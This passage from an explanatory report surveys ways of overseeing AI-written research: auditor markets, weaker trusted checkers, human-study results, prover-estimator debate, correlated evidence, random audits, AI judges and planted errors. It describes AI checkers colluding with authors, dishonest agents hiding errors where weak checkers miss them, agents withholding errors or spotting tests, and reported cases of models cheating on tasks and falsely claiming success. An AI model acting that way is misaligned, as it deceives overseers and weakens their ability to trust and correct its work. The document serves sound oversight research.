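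Tomašev and colleagues point out that this gives the author and the auditor a reason to collude by reporting a successful replication of a false result and splitting the money. To prevent this, they propose choosing auditors through a lottery that others can verify and hiding the author's identity from the auditors. Each auditor would also commit to a verdict before seeing anyone else's. An agent caught colluding would lose its reputation, its permissions and a deposit. The researchers expect these measures to make collusion highly unlikely and unprofitable, but have not tested them.

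Whether the deposit deters anyone depends on how often the market detects a false replication. If the auditor's share of the money is 50 and the chance of detection is 50%, a deposit of 50 removes the expected profit. At 10% the deposit has to be 450, and at 6%, the ceiling in the example from Ghanem's formula, it has to be about 780. A market that relied on outside monitoring would therefore need deposits many times larger than the sums at stake, which would exclude most honest auditors too. Having a second auditor repeat some of the replications would raise the detection rate and allow smaller deposits.

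Auditors can also fail honestly, which is a separate problem for the scheme. If they were no more capable than the best agent in PaperBenchX, most authors of sound research would not be paid until someone else tried.

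## Weaker trusted checkers, debate and human sampling

An overseer who fears collusion can use a checker that is very unlikely to deceive anyone, perhaps because it is too weak to plan a deception. Such a trusted checker usually knows less than the agent whose work it reads, so it misses more errors than a stronger checker would. In Song's experiment, for example, the lightweight reviewer found 24% of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 40%.

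Suppose the trusted checker has a miss rate of 60%, twice that of the untrusted checker in the earlier examples, and the same 10% false alarm rate. The agent again delivers 100 claims, 20 of them wrong. If the untrusted checker colludes, it passes every wrong claim and treats correct claims normally.

| Who checks | Residual error if the untrusted checker is honest | Residual error if it colludes | Cost per claim if honest | Cost per claim if it colludes |
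|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted checker only | 12% | 12% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Untrusted checker only | 6% | 20% | 24.0 | 10.0 |
| Both, and one flag is enough | 3.6% | 12% | 35.6 | 27.2 |

An overseer who can use only one of the two checkers should expect less error from the trusted one if the chance of collusion is above 43%. Using both never leads to more error than using the trusted checker alone, but humans have to review more claims. The 3.6% holds only if the two checkers miss errors independently, which is an optimistic assumption if the trusted checker is an older model from the same family.

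The 12% limit also assumes the author's errors are not deliberate. A dishonest author could put all its errors where the weaker trusted checker can't detect them, and the checker's miss rate would then approach 100%.

### Pointing to a flaw

A weak checker can often confirm an error it could not have found. In the earlier database example, a reviewer needs to know an odd fact about Python to suspect that the patch accepts the number 1. If someone suggests trying that number, any model that can run the code can confirm the mistake.

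An overseer can therefore let an untrusted critic search for flaws and have the trusted checker test each one it reports. The critic has to say where the flaw is and give a test that would expose it. Suppose the critic flags 14 of the 20 wrong claims and eight correct ones, as the untrusted checker did before. If the trusted checker confirms the 14 real flaws and dismisses seven of the eight false alarms, humans review 15 claims instead of 22, and the cost per claim falls from 24 to about 17.4.

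The residual error stays at 6%, because nobody tests the claims that the critic passes. If the trusted checker wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real flaws that the critic reports, the residual error rises to 7.4%. This arrangement limits how much human time a dishonest critic can waste with false accusations, but it doesn't stop a critic from colluding with the author by staying silent about flaws.

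Some flaws also have no simple test. A critic might object that the vitamin D analysis used the wrong control variables, and the author might reply that other researchers use the same ones. A weak checker would then have to judge which argument is better, and it may believe the more persuasive model.

### People who check a stronger model

A person who knows less about a subject than the AI is also a trusted but weaker checker. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do in this position. In the main experiment, led by the company Modulo Research, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language.

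For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer by GPT-4, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

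Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone got 75% right. After about 16 hours of research each, the participants were on average no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. It was still somewhat informative, because their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right. But many participants took a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One wrote that nothing had specifically disputed the AI's answer, so the AI must be correct.

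GPT-4's suggested research questions were also often unhelpful. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who chatted with it were right only 69% of the time. A group that also read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

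An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed its transcripts. On a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy raises accuracy only while people know things that the model doesn't. The message counts are weak evidence that people used it, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations.

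Debate, in which two debaters argue for different answers, has done better in other experiments. Recchia and colleagues cite studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues in which judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. But the adviser in those studies argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 50%. An AI adviser that can choose which answer to defend is usually right and much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method had beaten a leading model that chose which answer to defend.

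These results come from non-experts and old models, and nobody tested a critic that had to name a specific error. By contrast, reviewers with Queen and colleagues' audit agent found 14 times as many planted errors as those without it. That agent could search and cite the research records, while participants given GPT-4's suggestions had to find the evidence themselves. This fits the idea that a weak checker needs a specific flaw to test, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

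### Debate step by step

Debate gives the critic a reason to name such a flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One AI answers a question and divides its argument into smaller claims. Its opponent picks a claim it thinks is false, the first AI divides that claim further, and so on until the disputed claim is small enough for a human to judge. The debate is zero-sum, so a critic that cares about the reward has nothing to gain from approving a false result.

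*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The code's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step that relies on a library of shared code. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

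If each claim divides into ten smaller ones and the debate goes three levels deep, the full argument has 1,000 small claims, and the judge looks at only one of them. This works only if the critic can find the false claim. An author can divide its argument so that both sides know it contains an error but neither can find it. Barnes described this problem in 2020 after it arose in experiments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

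Their example is an author who claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both sides that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The author divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The critic can only guess which range to dispute. After three rounds, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having picked the false claim each time.

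### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer require the critic to find the error. The author, called Alice, still divides the argument into claims, but the critic, Bob, only estimates how likely the claims are to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
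3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is, which implies a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice bet on, she wins an amount proportional to the difference, and Bob loses it. If she bet on the wrong direction, she pays him.
5. Alice picks one subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and they repeat the process for that subclaim.
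6. At the last step, a human judges a small claim directly, and the final payment depends on how far Bob's probability was from the human's verdict.

For example, Bob might first give a claim a probability of 90% and then give its subclaims probabilities that imply only 60% for the claim. If Alice bet that 90% was too high, she wins 0.3 times the stake for that round. The stakes rise each round, so if Bob lies early and is caught late, he loses more than he gained.

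Alice now gains very little from obfuscation. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's probability for it is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error again at the next level, his probability is off by only about 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that wins on average with not much more computing than she uses, even if her argument is unstable. When no stable argument is available, the method may therefore reject a correct result, but instability doesn't lead it to accept a wrong one.

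Mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense. If a proof needs 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, then in the worst case the errors never coincide and some step is always wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The results are theoretical, and training could fall short of them. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but constructing it as the proof does requires knowing the true answers. The limit on Bob's computing also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the limit is useful only for arguments that divide each claim into a few parts. The guarantee covers average rewards over many debates, so it doesn't certify the verdict in any single debate. It also assumes that the human judges the last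 small claim correctly.

### Evidence that only seems independent

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes how the 2025 version of the method used independent evidence to make an argument stable. Several pieces of evidence supported each subclaim, and a majority vote combined them. If their errors were independent, each added piece made a wrong majority much less likely. But according to the 2025 version, this independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", meaning by asking the human judge questions.

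The judge can't verify that the studies' errors are independent, because each question concerns a single piece of evidence. Twenty studies that share a faulty dataset can each pass the same individual checks as 20 unrelated studies. Only the pattern of errors across many studies would show the difference, and a dishonest author can choose which weakness the studies share.

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper to correct an error in its main theorem, which three new co-authors had found and fixed. The revised theorem has no independence condition. Instead, it measures stability against the worst possible pattern of errors. An argument has stability ρ (the Greek letter rho) if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

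P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose 60 of 90 studies do, and each of those 60 has a 5% chance of a flaw that reverses its result. The majority disappears if at least 15 of them are flawed, which has a chance of about one in five million if the flaws are independent. But if 15 of the 60, chosen at random, are flawed together 20% of the time, the majority disappears 20% of the time, even though each study still has only a 5% chance of a flaw. This is the worst case, and it gives ρ = 4.

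If all 60 failed together, the majority would disappear only 5% of the time. The most damaging pattern of errors affects just enough of the evidence to change the result, as with the Cantelli bound for large panels.

Removing the independence condition makes the theorem safer but doesn't strengthen the evidence. In this example, an overseer who can't rule out shared flaws has to plan for an error of up to 20%. To justify the much smaller figure, the overseer would need to know how the studies were related, which the debate itself can't establish.

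### Errors shared across a body of research

The same problem becomes more serious when many AI-written papers support one decision. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute examine it in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). The paper is about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. It considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next, more capable model is safe. This research produces an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective.

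Their argument applies even if the research agents are honest. Honest agents will still make errors that nobody detects, because some tasks in alignment research have no clear criteria and people judge them badly. For example, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much more capable one. If developers train agents on human approval of such judgements, the remaining errors will be those that people tend to overlook. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would, or use arguments that people can't follow.

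In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because if a safety estimate is too optimistic, the developer may discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous model.

Combining the papers creates a separate problem, which would remain even if the uncertainty stated in each paper were correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper triples the odds against it. If the papers are independent, together they reduce the probability to about 0.002%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers' conclusions would have been the same even if the model were scheming. The probability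 of scheming is then about 9%, and further papers based on the same theory can't reduce it much.

In this example, somebody knew about the shared assumption and could estimate how likely it was to be wrong. In practice, some dependencies will be unknown, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. An overseer could base the decision on a few key papers instead, but would then have to trust whoever selected them. Safety engineers draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but they consider the general problem unsolved.

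The argument is stronger on how such errors could arise than on how common they are. As evidence that current models make errors on difficult work, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29%. But the developers detected these cases, so the figures don't show how many errors escape detection. The claim that AI-written research is more correlated than human research is also a prediction, though the high correlations between AI judges' errors support it.

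### Two replies

One reply is that agents could learn on tasks that people can grade and then do equally well on tasks that people can't. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and use that skill to design a better one. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over without a way to grade the harder task. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn their faults too.

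This objection is weaker if researchers can find substitutes with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two. Researchers could use tasks that experts can grade and non-experts can't, and see whether a method helps the non-experts. They could also give an agent the early notes from a completed research project that it couldn't have seen in training, and compare its conclusions with the project's eventual findings. Success on either would be encouraging, but the hardest judgements about future models might still differ from both.

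The other reply is that better oversight could divide a difficult judgement into easier ones, as debate does. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, and existing methods don't combine uncertain, correlated answers well. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this by having Bob state how likely each combination of subclaims is. But he does this for only a few subclaims at a time, so he may miss an assumption shared by two distant parts of an argument.

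Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers that people can read carefully. The agent's score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the condensed version. This would save reading time, but if the original papers share a mistaken conclusion, a condensed version that preserves it would still score well.

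### Auditing a random sample

However the checks work, the overseer needs to know how many wrong results they let through. The most direct way to find out is to pick some of the accepted results at random and have people check them thoroughly. This measures the remaining error without assuming anything about how the AI checkers' mistakes are related.

If a share e of the accepted results is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n results contains no wrong ones is

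P(no errors in the sample) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If 1% of the accepted results were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if people check 300 randomly chosen results and find all of them correct, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the accepted results are wrong. One wrong result in the sample would raise this limit to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%.

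The sample size doesn't grow with the number of accepted results, so human sampling costs less per result in a more productive project. At the earlier price of 100 units per human check, the audit costs 30,000 units, which is 30 per result if there are 1,000 accepted results and 0.3 if there are 100,000. A stricter target costs more, because showing that fewer than 0.1% of accepted results are wrong takes about 3,000 checks.

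A random audit can also expose collusion. The colluding checker in the earlier example passed all 20 wrong claims along with 72 correct ones, so 22% of the accepted claims were wrong. A random sample of 13 accepted claims would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong claim. The overseer should choose the sample after the agents have finished, so that they can't take extra care over the results that people will check.

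The calculation assumes that the human checks are reliable. If auditors recognise only half of the wrong results, a sample of 300 in which they find no errors shows only that the error rate is below 2%. If they missed 85% of wrong results, as the teams in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment did with known errors in published studies, the limit would be nearly 7%. Auditors who know that a result has already passed several checks may also look for confirmation that it is correct, as the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment did. Mixing in some unlabelled rejected results would make it harder for auditors to assume that everything is correct.

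An audit's error rate also doesn't show which results are wrong. Among 10,000 accepted results, a rate just under 1% could mean almost 100 wrong ones. If a deceptive agent places a single decisive falsehood among the 10,000, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Results that could do great damage therefore need their own checks. The error rate applies only to the period and models sampled, so an overseer has to sample again when either changes. Sampling can't settle the problem that Bowkis and colleagues raise, because every paper in a sample may be correct while the conclusion that people draw from all of them is wrong.

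### Replacing some human checks with AI judgements

It is tempting to let an AI judge do most of the audit. The simplest version, counting how many results the judge flags, gives a biased estimate, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations nevertheless treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply only rough corrections. A better correction starts from the judge's own error rates:

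share flagged = false alarm rate + (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate) × error rate.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's rates from a small human-labelled set, then uses this relation to convert a tolerable error rate into a limit on the share of results flagged. For the judge in the earlier examples, the share flagged is 10% plus 0.6 times the error rate, so it flags 10.6% of results if 1% are wrong and 11.2% if 2% are wrong. When errors are this rare, the estimate depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. If that rate is really 10.6% and the overseer believes it is 10%, an error rate of 1% will look like 2%.

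In another method, the judge assesses every result and people check a random subset. The overseer measures how far the judge's verdicts differ from the human ones on that subset and corrects the judge's overall score by that amount. The corrected score is an unbiased estimate, and the AI judgements make it more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no better than the model it judges, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

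The saving depends on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited AI judgements, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − r²)

labels without the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that r² is at most one half under their assumptions, which makes the limit 2. An overseer who would otherwise need 300 human checks would still need at least 150 for the same precision.

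The proof assumes that every result is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate must be unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model's own answers are right. This last condition fits a judge that is no more capable than the model if judging is about as hard as doing the task. When judging is much easier, as with a completed Sudoku grid, the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more. In a related finding, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed to a quarter. Sampling different kinds of result separately might also help somewhat.

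The savings were usually smaller in practice. On a large multiple-choice test, the factor went above 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and in comparisons of chatbot answers it always stayed below 2. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of a yes or no increased the savings slightly. The tested models are old, but the limit is a mathematical result that holds for any judge and model that meet the conditions.

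The judge in the earlier examples is right 86% of the time and the agent 80%, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply. Even so, the formula gives a factor of only 1.5, which means 200 human labels with the judge are as useful as 300 without it. If only 1% of the results are wrong, the same judge gives a factor of about 1.04, and the overseer would need 289 human labels instead of 300. An AI judge therefore saves the fewest human labels in the audits that matter most here, where earlier checks have already removed most of the errors.

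Dorner and colleagues also show that a weaker judge can mislead an overseer who is choosing between research agents. Suppose several agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right whenever the judge is right. Better agents correctly disagree with the judge more often, but the judge counts each disagreement as a mistake, so it ranks the agents in reverse order of accuracy. A trusted checker that is weaker than all the agents could do the same without any dishonesty.

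### Planted errors

Random audits are an inefficient way to measure a checker's miss rate, because most accepted results are correct. An overseer can instead insert results known to be wrong and count how many the checker passes. If it passes 30 of 100 planted errors, its miss rate for such errors is probably between 21% and 40%.

Planted errors can also test the human auditors. If the auditors find 60% of the planted errors, and real errors are equally hard to find, a clean audit of 300 results shows that the error rate is below about 1.7%. The bound would be 1% if the auditors caught every error.

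That condition is the method's weakness, because the method measures the miss rate only for the kinds of error that people plant. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, people who never think to plant errors that fall in the blind spot will measure a miss rate of 15%, when the true average is 30%.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder test, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a body of research and another team uses other agents to help find them. They hope to learn which kinds of error go undetected and which forms of review catch them. The test would cover a wider range of errors than people invent by hand, but only those that the first agent can think of and is willing to use. An untrusted agent might withhold its most effective errors. An untrusted checker might also recognise the planted errors as a test and report them while ignoring other errors.

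Random audits can supply more realistic examples of errors. When people find a wrong result that every AI checker accepted, the overseer can keep it private and use it to test later checkers. These errors should be harder to catch than most planted ones because they have already escaped detection once. However, this method only collects errors that human auditors can find.
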